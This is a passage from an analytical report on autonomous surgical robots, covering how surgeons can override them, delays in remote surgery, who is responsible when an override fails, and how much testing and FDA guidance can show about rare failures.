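At the Singapore hospital, 3.2% of patients needed an early repeat operation because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. The published percentages fit a group of about 31 patients, so this was probably one person, whose shin implant sat too far to one side and had to be removed after 20 months. One case can't establish a rate, but the error occurred even though bone holds its shape while the surgeon changes tools. Soft tissue can shift during the change, which leaves less room for error.

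### Correcting a movement without stopping it

In *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center design that lets the surgeon adjust an autonomous movement by pushing on the hand control. Software lays out a path for the instrument, and an imaginary point travels along it. A simulated spring pulls the instrument toward the point. The hand control is linked to the instrument, so the surgeon can feel the movement and push against it.

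The point obeys an ordinary equation of motion:

Ma + Dv = f + h

M is the point's simulated mass, a is its acceleration, D is a damping factor and v is its speed. The constant force f drives the point forwards, and h is the part of the surgeon's push that acts along the path. At a steady speed the acceleration is zero, so v = (f + h)/D.

In the experiments, f was 2 newtons. Without friction in the hand control, pushing back with 1 newton would halve the speed, and pushing back with 2 newtons would stop the movement. Pushing forwards with 1 newton would increase the speed by half. With the values the researchers chose (M = 0.01 kg and D = 10 newton-seconds per metre), the speed settles within a few thousandths of a second.

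This design is attractive because a worried person with a hand on the control would probably push back anyway, and pushing back needs no button. The surgeon can also take control without first having to match hand and instrument, because the two always stay matched. When the surgeon switches from autonomy to assistance, the path widens into an invisible tube, which had a radius of 1 to 10 mm in the experiments. The surgeon can move the instrument freely inside the tube and feels resistance at its wall. A further switch gives ordinary teleoperation.

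The surgeon controls the gripper throughout. In a suturing test on a training pad, the robot carried a stitching device from one target to the next, but it placed a stitch only when the user closed the gripper. This division of work is sensible because piercing tissue is harder to reverse than moving to the next target.

During autonomous movement, however, the surgeon can change the speed but not the route. A sideways push stretches the spring, and the instrument returns to the path when the push ends. If the path leads to the wrong duct, slowing down only gives the surgeon time to switch modes. Hagmann and colleagues want the user to acknowledge every change of mode. That makes sense when the robot is about to gain autonomy, but a surgeon who urgently needs control shouldn't have to confirm it with a second action.

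The researchers have run technical tests of the system but have not yet tested it with clinicians. In one test, the instrument met a virtual wall after 2.2 seconds and stopped where the wall's resistance balanced the driving force, but nobody was touching the hand control. Experts also designed each path by hand. A test with clinicians would need to show whether a tired surgeon accidentally slows the robot by resting a hand on the control.

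### Whether the surgeon's command should always win

A robot that always obeys the surgeon will also carry out the surgeon's mistakes. For example, blood might spurt across the picture while the robot is dissecting 5 mm from an artery, and the surgeon might take control, flinch and jerk the hand control towards the artery. Calm surgeons can be wrong too. In the experiment with cutting lines drawn on images of gallbladder removals, surgeons rejected about 23% of the correct suggestions.

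The case for giving the surgeon priority is still strong. A robot designed to block bad commands can also block correct ones, and is most likely to do so when it has misidentified the anatomy with high confidence. The surgeon may also know something the robot can't sense, such as a warning from the anaesthetist that the patient's blood pressure is falling.

Software can arguably limit an instrument's movement without taking authority away from the surgeon. Orthopaedic robots already do this in two ways, which *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty* calls haptic control and boundary control. In haptic control, the robot's arm resists movement at the edge of the planned volume, as the Mako's does. *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance* describes a knee robot that can also use boundary control, stopping the saw blade at that edge.

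Boundary control lets the surgeon move the tool freely but disables it outside the planned zone. *A novel handheld robotic-assisted system for unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* describes the NAVIO, a handheld cutter that does this by either pulling its spinning tip inside a guard or slowing the tip to a stop. If a startled surgeon swings the NAVIO out of the zone, it won't cut. Disabling the tool protects soft tissue less well, because even closed scissors can tear a vessel if they hit it hard enough.

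A speed limit would deal better with the flinch beside the artery. In an example with invented figures, the surgeon's hand jerks 60 mm in 0.2 seconds and the robot scales movements down to a fifth. The instrument tip would move 12 mm without a limit, well past the artery, but only 2 mm with a limit of 10 mm per second. With the limit, the tip never reaches the artery if the hand is back where it started within half a second. The surgeon still decides where the instrument goes, but a deliberate movement of 12 mm now takes at least 1.2 seconds.

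Forbidden zones restrict the surgeon more. If the artery starts to bleed, the surgeon has to clip it, but the zone protecting it would block the repair. The zone may also be in the wrong place, since soft tissue moves after the software maps it.

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, point out that such limits can work against what a surgeon consciously intends. They conclude that the surgeon must be able to override the limit, and must have enough time and information to decide whether to do so. They also recommend that the surgeon check the limit more often if a learning algorithm set it.

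The system can require a separate, deliberate action, such as holding down a pedal, to lift a limit on the robot's motion. A startled surgeon might jerk a hand but is unlikely to press the right pedal at the same moment. This approach therefore works well for speed limits, and for forbidden zones if the surgeon can lift them quickly.

A stop command should always take priority, whoever on the team gives it, because nobody could correct a robot that ignored stops. The robot should respond by putting the instruments into the safe holding state for that step instead of cutting the power. A mistaken stop can still do some harm, for example by leaving a clip half closed, but the surgeon can tell the robot to resume.

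### Overriding a robot from a distance

The surgeon may not be in the same building as the robot. On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Florida, removed the prostate of a patient 35 miles away in the first such operation between two US hospitals, according to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026). The operation was part of a research study that had already included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, which are more than 7,000 miles apart.

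Earlier in the year, XCath used its Iris robot in Panama for the first remote removal of a clot from a stroke patient, as reported in Prensa Libre's *Telerrobótica, clave en la lucha contra el tiempo* (2026). Speed is the main argument for treating strokes remotely, because the brain can lose about two million neurons a minute. All of this was teleoperation, and supervising an autonomous robot from a distance raises different problems.

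Distance slightly delays both the video the surgeon sees and the commands the surgeon sends. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, so a round trip takes about 0.6 milliseconds over 35 miles and at least 113 milliseconds between Orlando and Luanda. Indirect cable routes, cameras, video compression and network equipment add more, and on a short link nearly all the delay comes from the equipment.

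Surgeons can tolerate a fair amount of delay in teleoperation. *Transatlantic robot-assisted telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2001) describes the removal of a gallbladder in Strasbourg from a console in New York, with an average delay of 155 milliseconds. In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (Xu, Perez and colleagues, 2014), 16 medical students practised on a simulator with delays of up to a second. Delays of up to 200 milliseconds had little effect, and 300 milliseconds was still workable. The work became tiring at 400 to 500 milliseconds and very difficult from 800. These results may not be a good guide to what an experienced surgeon can manage when operating on a patient.

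A surgeon who is teleoperating can compensate by moving a little and waiting for the picture to catch up. An autonomous robot keeps moving in the meantime, so the distance it travels before a stop becomes

x = v(r + s + d)

where d is the round-trip delay. For the needle advancing at 5 mm per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds raises the distance from 7.5 mm to 9 mm. The surgeon's reaction still accounts for most of it. Supervision may therefore tolerate longer delays than teleoperation does, provided that the robot moves slowly. But if the surgeon has to take over, the stricter limit for teleoperation applies from that moment, so the link has to meet it all along.

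Delay causes more problems for corrections than for stops. With a design like Hagmann and colleagues', a remote surgeon would feel the instrument's resistance late and might push too hard. Delayed forces can also make the hand control and instrument oscillate. A correction may no longer fit the situation when it arrives, as when a command to open an empty gripper reaches the robot just after the gripper has closed on an artery. If each command carried the time of the image the surgeon was looking at, the robot could reject an order to cut or release when the instrument's state had changed since then, though stop commands should not need this check.

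The robot should expect a signal from the surgeon's console many times a second. If the link fails and the signal stops, the robot should go into the holding state for that step, as it would if the surgeon released a hold-to-run pedal, and it shouldn't start anything irreversible. The team might allow a few exceptions in advance, such as letting the robot finish closing a clip around an artery, because stopping halfway could be worse. When the link returns, the robot should discard any commands that were waiting, and the surgeon should check the picture before moving anything.

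Someone beside the patient must then be able to operate. Patel's patient had a qualified surgeon in the room. The bedside surgeon also needs a stop button, which should override the remote surgeon's commands if the two disagree, because the bedside surgeon sees the patient without delay. This safeguard is hardest to provide in places without such a surgeon, where remote surgery would be most valuable.

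### Whether the power to override amounts to control

Being able to override the robot at any time does not necessarily put the surgeon in control of it. Even if the surgeon is watching and the robot obeys every stop, not stopping a movement may not mean that the surgeon chose to allow it.

A surgeon who doesn't stop a movement hasn't necessarily allowed it, because the movement may finish before the surgeon can stop it. If scissors close in 0.3 seconds, the surgeon needs one second to react, and the robot needs another half second to stop, the cut is complete 1.2 seconds before the stop takes effect. One of the risks Agler listed is that the stop button can work as designed and still make no difference.

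It is less clear whether a surgeon can stop slower errors in time. If a bone mill moving at 5 mm per second strays into a ligament, a surgeon who stops it after 1.5 seconds probably prevents some of the damage, but not the first 7.5 mm. If the robot targets the wrong bile duct, the surgeon may have minutes to object but see no reason to, because the anatomy is misleading or because of automation bias.

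The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, the group argued that having a person in the loop isn't enough if that person merely presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ficuciello and colleagues apply the same standard to surgery, where approval or override counts as meaningful control only if the surgeon has the time and information to make an informed judgement and act on it.

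By this standard, the surgeon doesn't control the closing of the scissors, but can control whether the cut happens at all if the robot has to ask first. A robot that announces a cut and goes ahead after three seconds unless somebody objects will cut even if the surgeon is distracted, whereas waiting for approval would only delay the cut. For irreversible steps, requiring approval is clearly better in most circumstances.

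Ficuciello and colleagues consider some exceptions. A patient might benefit from a robot that plans and acts faster than any surgeon, leaving the surgeon only a brief chance to veto. They also suggest that when an aneurysm (a bulge in a weakened artery) bleeds severely, it might be right for a robot to stabilise the patient without waiting for anyone. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" and accept that it means giving up meaningful control of that task.

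A robot sometimes has to act before a surgeon could approve. For example, a needle robot has to loosen its grip when the patient hiccups, and there seems to be little reason to object to that. Stopping a haemorrhage without approval is much riskier, because the robot could block the wrong vessel. It would be justified only if the robot had proved better than a surgeon at that task and waiting for approval would do more harm than the robot's likely mistakes. People would still exercise control beforehand, by deciding in which emergencies the robot may act without approval.

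How closely the surgeon must watch the robot to keep meaningful control also depends on the tissue. ROBODOC and STAR each carry out a chosen task under supervision, but Ficuciello and colleagues argue that STAR needs closer watching. The bowel it operates on moves with breathing and blood flow, so the surgeon has to judge whether the robot has adjusted correctly as well as whether the original plan was sound.

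In microsurgery, a robot might join blood vessels too small for most surgeons to sew. One reason to automate this work is that few people can do it. But if only those few can recognise when the robot is going wrong, a stop button gives a less skilled surgeon little real control. Training people specifically to supervise might help, although they would still be unable to take over the sewing.

In November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a new category of technology called "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy". How much the surgeon guides such a robot depends on which steps need approval, what the surgeon can see before giving it, and how quickly the robot acts afterwards. Readers can't determine these details from a product name alone.

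### Who is responsible when an override fails

Ficuciello and colleagues propose that a surgeon may be responsible for harm done by an autonomous robot if the surgeon neglected the duties of control and more care might have prevented the harm. A surgeon who carried out those duties properly can rebut the blame, which may then fall on others with duties, including hospitals, engineers, manufacturers and insurers. It can't fall on the robot, because the robot isn't a moral agent. This is an ethical position, and courts may divide liability differently.

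If the robot's scissors cut the wrong duct in 0.3 seconds without the surgeon's approval, the surgeon passes both tests. Whoever designed the robot to cut without approval is responsible, and so is the hospital if it knowingly accepted that design. If a bone mill cuts a ligament while the surgeon is looking elsewhere, the surgeon has neglected a clear duty. But the manufacturer may share the blame, because it could foresee that attention would lapse and still made the surgeon the only safeguard.

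Blame is harder to assign when a surgeon approves the wrong duct. The surgeon was careless if they agreed after only a glance, but made an honest mistake if they examined the anatomy properly and were misled by the same illusion as the robot. If the robot had already highlighted the wrong duct on the screen, its designers contributed to that mistake.

Responsibility can be unclear even in the operating room. Liow and colleagues note that the TSolution One needs a company employee on site to control the robot and handle technical problems. A hospital using such a robot has to decide beforehand who watches the soft tissue, who holds the stop button, and whether the employee may restart the robot after the surgeon has stopped it.

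Ficuciello and colleagues suggest telling patients, as part of informed consent, that the surgeon can override the robot. They think this matters most when a robot is new and nobody has reliable figures on how it behaves. An honest explanation would also include which steps happen too fast for anyone to stop.

After an injury, investigators can apply the two tests only if the robot has recorded the image the surgeon saw, when the error first became visible, when any command was given, and when the instrument stopped. A record showing only that the surgeon did not press the stop button would make the surgeon look negligent, even if there had been no time to press it.

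## What testing can and cannot show about rare cases

Before an autonomous robot operates on patients, its makers need evidence that the robot and its surgeon can handle unusual events. The best-known demonstrations in soft tissue used only four to eight animals or organs. Samples that small can show that a robot can do the task, but they are far too small to show how often it would fail.

### Edge cases and why no list of them is complete

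An edge case is a situation that rarely arises in normal use and in which the robot may behave differently than it did in ordinary tests. For a gallbladder robot, one example is a patient in whom a duct from the right side of the liver joins the cystic duct, as happens in about 2% of people.

An edge case can be in distribution. The unusual duct is rare, but a policy may have learned from recordings that include it. Common events in surgery, such as bleeding, can be out of distribution if the policy's recordings contained none. An edge case also isn't necessarily a failure, because the robot may cope with it.

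Engineers can list edge cases, but these can combine in too many ways to test them all. Twenty conditions that may each be present or absent, such as smoke, inflammation, scar tissue from an earlier operation and a worn cable in the gripper, form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations overall. Most combinations are probably harmless, but nobody knows in advance which are harmful.

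The robot also creates edge cases. If it drops a clip behind the liver or twists the gallbladder the wrong way, the resulting scene does not appear in any recording of a surgeon operating. A new instrument or software update can create others.

Statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of event, even though nobody can complete the list. The Good–Turing estimate does this using the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a hospital records at most one unusual event per operation, and after 500 operations 15 kinds of event have each occurred once. The chance that the next operation will involve a kind the hospital has not recorded is then about 15/500, or 3%. The estimate does not show what the new event will be or how much harm it will do.

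If a situation arises in one operation in 1,000, a series of 1,000 operations has a 63% chance of including it at least once. Even then, a single success would leave the robot's failure rate in that situation almost unknown.

### The main demonstrations

SRT-H is probably the most advanced demonstration of a learned policy in soft-tissue surgery. Kim and colleagues tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body and reported the results in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The robot gripped the gallbladder, then placed three clips and made one cut on each of two structures, the duct and the artery. It backed away after every clip and cut, which brought the total to 17 tasks. It completed the procedure on all eight gallbladders without human help, in just over five minutes each on average.

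SRT-H has two networks. One takes the camera images and produces a verbal instruction, either the next task or a correction such as moving an arm to the left. The other turns that instruction and the images into movements. The robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, so it must have gone slightly off course nearly 50 times in the eight runs. The recoveries are impressive, but success depended on the corrections working every time they were needed.

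The experiment left out much of what makes the operation dangerous. A gallbladder outside the body doesn't bleed or move with breathing. People had also exposed the duct and artery, so the robot never had to dissect inflamed tissue to find them. The eight successes therefore provide little evidence about whether SRT-H would mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct.

In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi and colleagues had STAR sew together two ends of the small bowel in four living pigs, which they then observed for a week. The robot generated plans, the operator chose one, and the robot carried it out. It stitched more consistently than expert surgeons did. This was a harder setting than SRT-H's, but STAR relied more on explicit planning, so its results give little evidence of how a learned policy would behave in a living animal.

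An earlier version of STAR needed more help. Shademan and colleagues reported in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) that it sewed bowel through open cuts, outside the body and in living pigs. People assisted in about 40% of the runs, for example by holding the thread.

### How much a series of successes proves

Let p be the robot's true chance of failing in a run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

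(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate at which a perfect record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For SRT-H's eight gallbladders, the upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row without a failure about one time in 20. For STAR's four pigs, the bound is 53%, if all four count as successes. These bounds are the highest failure rates that the experiments can't rule out at this level of confidence, and the true rates could be much lower.

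| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

If a robot completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a good approximation for more than about 20 runs. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if the robot fails once.

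Counting tasks instead of whole procedures doesn't lower the upper bound on the failure rate per procedure. SRT-H completed 136 tasks on its eight gallbladders, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% per task. But a robot that failed in 2.2% of tasks would have a 31% chance of failing at least once in a 17-task procedure, the same bound that comes from counting the eight procedures.

Comparing a robot with surgeons also takes many operations. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of gallbladder removals. Showing that a robot's rate is below the higher figure would take about 830 operations without an injury, and showing that it is below the lower figure would take about 2,000. A robot exactly as safe as surgeons would pass such a test only 5% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a robot must be much safer than the limit it is tested against. A robot with a true failure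 rate of one in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

All these figures assume independent runs that resemble the operations to come. Repeated runs on the same patient or piece of tissue are worth less than the same number on different ones, and a standard correction shows how much less:

N′ = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of runs, m is the number on each patient or piece of tissue, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If engineers did 100 runs on each of 30 pieces of tissue and ρ was 0.1, the 3,000 runs would be equivalent to about 275 independent ones. With no failures, the bound would be about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 runs were independent.

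Retraining weakens the evidence further. A policy retrained on new recordings may handle bleeding better but place clips slightly worse, so the earlier version's successes don't necessarily apply to it. A company that retrains its policy every few months might never complete 3,000 runs with any one version.

### Counting runs in which a person helped

Whether STAR's 2016 result is good or poor depends on how one counts the assisted runs. If ten runs all ended well but a person helped in four of them, the success rate would be 100% if assisted runs count as successes and 60% if only unassisted runs do.

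| Treatment of the assisted runs | Result | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 10 of 10 | 26% |
| Count them as failures | 6 of 10 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 6 of 6 | 39% |

Counting assisted runs as successes is reasonable when measuring whether the robot and its supervisor can do the task together. When measuring whether the robot can work alone, counting them as failures is the cautious choice, although the robot might have finished some of them without help. Leaving them out is the worst option because people tend to help when a run is going badly, so the remaining runs are mostly the easy ones.

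The type of help matters too. Reloading a clip applier is routine, but pulling the needle away from an artery prevents an injury. Holding the thread falls in between, because it doesn't avert immediate danger to the patient, but a robot that regularly needs it can't sew without an assistant.

The intervention rate also depends on the supervisor. A cautious supervisor will step in more often than a confident one watching the same robot, which makes the robot look worse. On tissue outside the body, researchers could correct for this by randomly selecting some runs in which nobody may help, even if the supervisor wants to. If the robot succeeded in six of ten such runs in which the supervisor had wanted to intervene, about 60% of the interventions in the other runs were probably unnecessary.

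A useful report would therefore give three figures: how often the task ended well, how often the robot finished without corrective help, and how often help prevented harm. It would count self-corrections separately. A run in which SRT-H corrects itself is not a failure, but a later version that needed 12 self-corrections per gallbladder instead of six would be concerning even if every run ended well.

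### Testing the whole handover

Testing the monitor, the warning and the surgeon separately can make the system look safer than it is, because the same problem may cause all three to fail. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of failures and a surgeon watching the screen misses 10%. If the misses were independent, both would miss only 0.5% of failures, but a shared cause would raise that figure.

Now suppose that in 4% of failures smoke hides the instruments, and neither the monitor nor the surgeon can see anything wrong. Their individual miss rates can still be 5% and 10%, but together they miss at least the 4% hidden by smoke. The combined rate is about 4.1%, eight times as high as the separate tests would suggest. (These figures are invented.)

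The parts of a takeover can affect each other in less obvious ways. Frequent false alarms may make a surgeon slower to react to a real one. A holding state that works well when the surgeon responds promptly may fail during a longer delay, as the tissue swells or the clip works loose. Neither problem can show up in a test if the surgeon already knows where the fault is.

Huang and colleagues tested only detection, by replaying recordings of laboratory tasks, and their method doesn't cover recovery from a failure. Thompson and colleagues included handover requests in their tissue-pulling runs, but they used chicken and bovine muscle, which couldn't bleed while a person decided how to respond. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence of detection, handover and recovery with a surgeon supervising a learned policy in a living animal.

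Such a test could use the half-closed clip. The surgeon would supervise a series of clippings without knowing which one would go wrong. The researchers would record when the fault began, when the alarm sounded, when the surgeon took the controls, when the surgeon identified the fault, and how much blood the animal lost. They could then compare warnings and holding states by their effect on bleeding as well as on reaction time.

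Faults would have to be rare during the test, because a surgeon who sees one clip in two fail will watch every clip closely, which isn't how people supervise a reliable robot. With one fault in 50 clippings, producing 59 faults would take 2,950 clippings. Even if surgeons handled all 59 correctly, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 5%. A company may be tempted to leave out the boredom of real supervision because including it makes the experiment expensive, but that boredom is one of the main things the experiment needs to reproduce.

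### Staged failures and natural ones

Researchers usually cause most of the failures they use to test a monitor. This works only if the staged failures are about as hard to detect as the natural ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, they weren't:

| Camera used by FoMo-FD | Staged failures detected | Natural failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 227 of 230 (98.7%) | 79 of 90 (87.8%) |
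| Fixed | 130 of 230 (56.5%) | 18 of 90 (20.0%) |

With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD missed 1.3% of the staged failures and 12.2% of the natural ones, a miss rate about nine times as high. The overall detection rate of 95.6% mostly reflects the staged failures because there were more of them. Huang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 92.8% to 97.4% for that rate. The detection rate for natural failures, 87.8%, lies well below this interval because the interval accounts for chance variation but not for a change in the mix of staged and natural failures.

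Some of the natural failures were easy to detect. FoMo-FD with the wrist camera caught all 20 needle drops and 38 of 40 insecure grasps. It caught only 21 of the 30 cases in which the robot failed to line up a ring with its post or a shunt with its opening, and these misalignments accounted for nine of its 11 misses.

The staged failures were mostly more abrupt than the natural misalignments. The researchers forced the gripper open, moved the tissue, pushed the needle or drew blood on the image. A misalignment can develop through a series of small movements that each look normal, which is presumably why a monitor with a short memory detects it poorly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of staging a failure from the effect of its type. To do that, researchers would need to stage misalignments too and check whether FoMo-FD detected them as poorly as the natural ones.

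This problem gets worse as robots improve. In the tissue-retraction task, the policy succeeded in all 20 runs in which nobody interfered, so all 40 failures in that part of the test were staged. A robot that failed once in 1,000 runs would need about 90,000 runs to produce 90 natural failures. If a robot is safe enough to consider using on patients, nearly all the evidence about its monitor will have to come from staged failures.

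### Simulation, animals, fault injection and patients

Simulation is the only practical way to carry out very large numbers of runs. A hundred computers running at real speed could complete 3,000 five-minute operations in two and a half hours. Engineers can also repeat exactly the same emergency with and without a handover, which is impossible in a patient. And because they don't have to wait for rare conditions to occur, they can test each one heavily and then combine the results:

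p = Σ qᵢfᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of operations with condition i, and fᵢ is the robot's failure rate under that condition. If 10% of gallbladders are inflamed and the robot fails in 2% of those and 0.1% of the others, its overall failure rate is 0.29% (all figures here are invented). If 20% are inflamed, it rises to 0.48%. A simulator can estimate fᵢ, but the shares have to come from patients, and any condition that nobody has thought of is missing from the sum.

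Simulated tissue may also behave differently from real tissue. The guidewire monitor described earlier did far worse in 3D-printed veins than in simulation. Three thousand simulated successes would show only that the robot seldom fails in the simulator. To conclude more than that, engineers have to show that the simulator correctly predicts results on real tissue, including which runs will fail.

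Animal studies can test takeover on living tissue, which bleeds, moves with breathing and heals, and can include the whole team, the alarms and the time pressure. No other test before clinical use can show whether a surgeon regains control before a real haemorrhage becomes uncontrollable. But these studies will always use few animals. A study of four has a 94% chance of revealing a problem that occurs in half of operations, but only a 4% chance of revealing one that occurs in 1%. Laboratory pigs are also usually young and healthy, without the scars and long-standing inflammation that make gallbladder surgery difficult in people.

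Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault, such as freezing the camera or loosening a clip, in simulation, on a test bench or in animals. Staged failures differ from natural ones and can exaggerate the monitor's detection rate, which is a serious objection to using them to measure detection. They can still provide good evidence about the later stages of a handover, including holding states and takeovers, because once a clip is half open and the artery is bleeding, the surgeon faces much the same problem whether the robot or a researcher caused it. Researchers also know exactly when the fault began, which makes delays easier to measure.

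Fault injection is limited mainly by the imagination of the people choosing the faults, who tend to inject the ones they designed the robot to handle. It would help to have an independent team choose the faults without telling the engineers, and to recreate near misses from real operations.

Only operations on patients can provide reliable figures on how often edge cases occur and what they lead to. A hospital can start collecting these figures in shadow mode, where a surgeon operates by teleoperation while the policy calculates movements that the robot doesn't carry out. Reviewers then look for moments when the policy would have cut a different structure. Running the monitor as well would show how often it raises false alarms in real patients. But shadow mode can't test how the policy responds to the results of its own mistakes, so it can't replace tests in which the policy controls the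 instruments.

In the next stage, the robot would perform steps that a surgeon can easily reverse, such as holding tissue aside, and only later place clips or cut. Collecting large numbers of operations becomes feasible at this point, since twenty hospitals that each removed 150 gallbladders a year would complete 3,000. The case for staged clinical use is that no earlier test can provide certainty, so waiting for it would mean never using the robot.

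Patients may be harmed while the evidence accumulates. If the robot seriously injured 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no serious injury in the first 100. Patients should be told about this risk before they agree to take part, and the hospitals should decide in advance how many injuries would stop the programme. The hospitals also need to follow up every patient, because voluntary reports miss many problems and surgeons often don't recognise a bile duct injury during the operation.

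These tests work best in sequence. Simulation can search for dangerous combinations of conditions, bench and animal tests can check whether they are dangerous in practice, and fault injection can test the response to them. Clinical use should begin only when the remaining uncertainty concerns rare events and a surgeon can still prevent or repair most of the harm. An irreversible cut that takes a third of a second meets the last condition only if the surgeon approves it first.

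### The FDA's draft guidance and December workshop

The FDA released its draft guidance on surgical robots on 24 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates from the agency's medical devices centre. Medmarc describes the draft as apparently the centre's first formal guidance on the subject, although surgeons in the United States were using robots by 1992. FDA guidance contains nonbinding recommendations.

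The draft recommends clinical and non-clinical tests for teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. Kelly's list of topics includes system stability and delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

Several of these teleoperation measures matter for handover. A surgeon who takes control needs instruments that respond without jumping, a clear picture and little delay. But a robot could score well on all of them and still request a handover too late, because teleoperation involves no handover requests and no autonomous policy that might be wrong.

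News reports differ on what the FDA's draft guidance covers. *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* (Fornell, 2026) describes it as covering all types of robotic systems. According to Medmarc's more detailed account, it excludes autonomous and remotely operated robots, as well as certain interventional catheters.

These exclusions apply to some of the robots that another US agency is paying to develop. In August, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, according to Medmarc. Some of these robots would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

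RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in the draft guidance, align the draft with the agency's other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations.

The last request matters most for rare cases. If companies may replace some animal tests with simulation, the guidance should specify how they must show that the simulator predicts real failures. A good rule would probably let companies use simulation to estimate how often a known problem occurs, but still require animals for the first test of a handover during real bleeding. For autonomous robots, the guidance should also require companies to report assisted runs separately and to say which failures they staged.

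The workshop on 2 and 3 December dealt with the systems the draft leaves out. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, regulatory specialists, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience. According to Medmarc's outline, the programme covered terminology, the main technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy, including for devices not yet on the market. RAPS reports from the event that developments in several fields have accelerated the autonomous capabilities of medical robots.

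Companies' success rates can't be compared if they define terms differently. For example, one company may count a run as autonomous when a person holds the thread, while another doesn't. "Handover", "override" and "failure" need shared definitions too. Agreeing on them would be a modest result for a two-day meeting, but the FDA would need these definitions before it could set a limit on failed handovers.

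An FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI covers evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The agency took comments on it until 19 October, but the law firm Katten stresses that it is a framework for dialogue, not draft guidance or policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on both topics is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. Unless the final guidance has a wider scope than the draft, companies will still have no specific guidance on how to test a handover from an autonomous robot.
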